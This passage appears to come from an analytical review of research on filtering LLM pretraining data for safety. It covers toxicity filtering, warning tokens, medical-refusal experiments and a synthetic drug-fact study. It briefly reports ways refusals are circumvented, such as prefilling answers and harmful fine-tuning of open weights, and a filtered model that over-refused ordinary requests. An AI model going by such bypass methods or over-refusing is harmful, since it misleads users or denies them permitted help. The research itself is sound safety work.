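Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse, and Maini and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. The five-point rise is weak support for this, because they report no repeated runs, and keeping only pages scored 0 is a very strict filter. The later gains are larger, but they come from adding rewritten text and examples of good conduct, so they show that a model benefits from training on text about harm, not that it needs the original pages.

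The success rate fell further, to about 8%, when the researchers inserted a warning token into harmful text during pretraining and steered the model away from producing that token. Introducing the token only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found that models were often most robust when the first 20% to 60% of training used only safe text and the rewritten material was added afterwards. So even if a model needs some exposure to harm, it may not need it from the start of training.

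Rewriting also shifts the data in unintended ways. For example, it can turn a web page about a historical crime into a bedtime conversation. A developer who rewrites many pages about one group's history would keep the subject in the data but change its presentation.

### Refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment, however, seems to show that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject without having been trained on text about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests normally. If a model must know a subject to respond to it properly, the models trained without medical text should have done worse than the unfiltered model.

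The model trained with token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model but refused ordinary requests hardly more often. The model trained with loss masking, which keeps medical words in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with a document filter did badly because it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic, and it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

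These are averages over three rounds of refusal training, so the twofold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a rate can't exceed 100%, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most half of the health questions. More refusal training might have narrowed the gap.

Rathi and Radford think the model trained with token removal had an easier task. It had never read most medical words, so it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Insults can't be identified this way, because they usually consist of common words that a filtered model has seen in harmless sentences.

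Their other tests fit this account. Linear probes on the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical words almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model. But small models trained with token filtering were much worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another. That is a serious limit for weapons knowledge, because a useful model has to tell dangerous questions about a virus from harmless ones.

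### Manner and fact

O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. One plausible answer is that toxicity is a way of speaking, while weapons knowledge consists of facts. A model that knows English can insult someone without having read many insults, so it has to represent toxicity to avoid it. It can't easily work out a laboratory protocol from grammar and general knowledge, so removing the protocol from the training data removes the ability. If so, the findings on toxicity and on scientific knowledge are compatible.

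In the best controlled test of this idea, *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a set of drugs and effects and trained small models on sentences about them. They treated it as harmless to state that a drug causes heart failure, because a patient might need the warning, but harmful to name such a drug when someone asks for one. They removed every sentence that went from a dangerous effect to the drug that causes it, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

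The filtered model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers started its answer for it, a common way around refusals, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned the facts from the warnings, and had learned to reason backwards from sentences about safe effects. When the researchers also filtered out the warnings, both rates fell close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

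This supports half of the explanation, with a qualification. A model can lack a fact, but only if no harmless text states or implies it, which is the difficulty Wei raised about biology. The results of rewriting also fit the explanation. When the researchers reworded the harmful sentences to call the effect dangerous, the model gave harmful answers more often than with filtering, 43.0% and 62.0% of the time. The reworded sentences still named the drug. Maini and colleagues' rewriting helped on real web pages, where the harm often lay in how a page treated its subject. The comparison is loose because the models in the artificial experiment had only 135 million parameters and were trained on text built from templates.

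Li, Tang and colleagues then tested adding a short label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of educational web text, without changing the passage's facts or manner. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with these labels throughout pretraining caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for one given them only in later training. It also raised slightly more false alarms, with precision of 94.9% compared with 97.8%. Both models were trained on the same web text, already filtered for safety by its makers, so a model can get better at recognising harm without seeing more of it. The model without labels in pretraining also caught up quickly as its size increased, which suggests that larger models may have less need for early examples.

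However, labels don't replace filtering for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because that developer can't control how others fine-tune and use the model. In a test without that control, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### What would refute the explanation

The evidence has a large gap because the two sets of studies used different filters and removed different kinds of content. Longpre and colleagues and Maini and colleagues removed whole documents, and their models handled harm worse. Rathi and Radford's document filter also did badly, although it removed medical facts. Only token removal clearly beat the unfiltered model, and none of these studies tried it on toxic text. The contrast could therefore come mostly from how the filters work rather than from the difference between manner and fact.

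A developer could separate the two by training one model on unfiltered data and four on filtered data, then giving all five the same refusal training. The four filtered models would cover each combination of method (removing documents or removing tokens) and target (toxic or medical content). If removing toxic tokens improved refusals as much as removing medical tokens did, the explanation would be wrong about toxicity. If only removing medical tokens improved refusals, the explanation would be much stronger.

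The claim about toxicity would also fail if larger models, trained on equal amounts of text with and without toxic pages, recognised and avoided toxicity equally well. The claim about knowledge is easier to test now, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could train the filtered and unfiltered versions to refuse dangerous questions about viruses while answering ordinary ones about vaccines and infections. If the filtered model confused the two kinds of question more often, removing the facts would have reduced the control that a developer needs, even though the model knew less that was dangerous.
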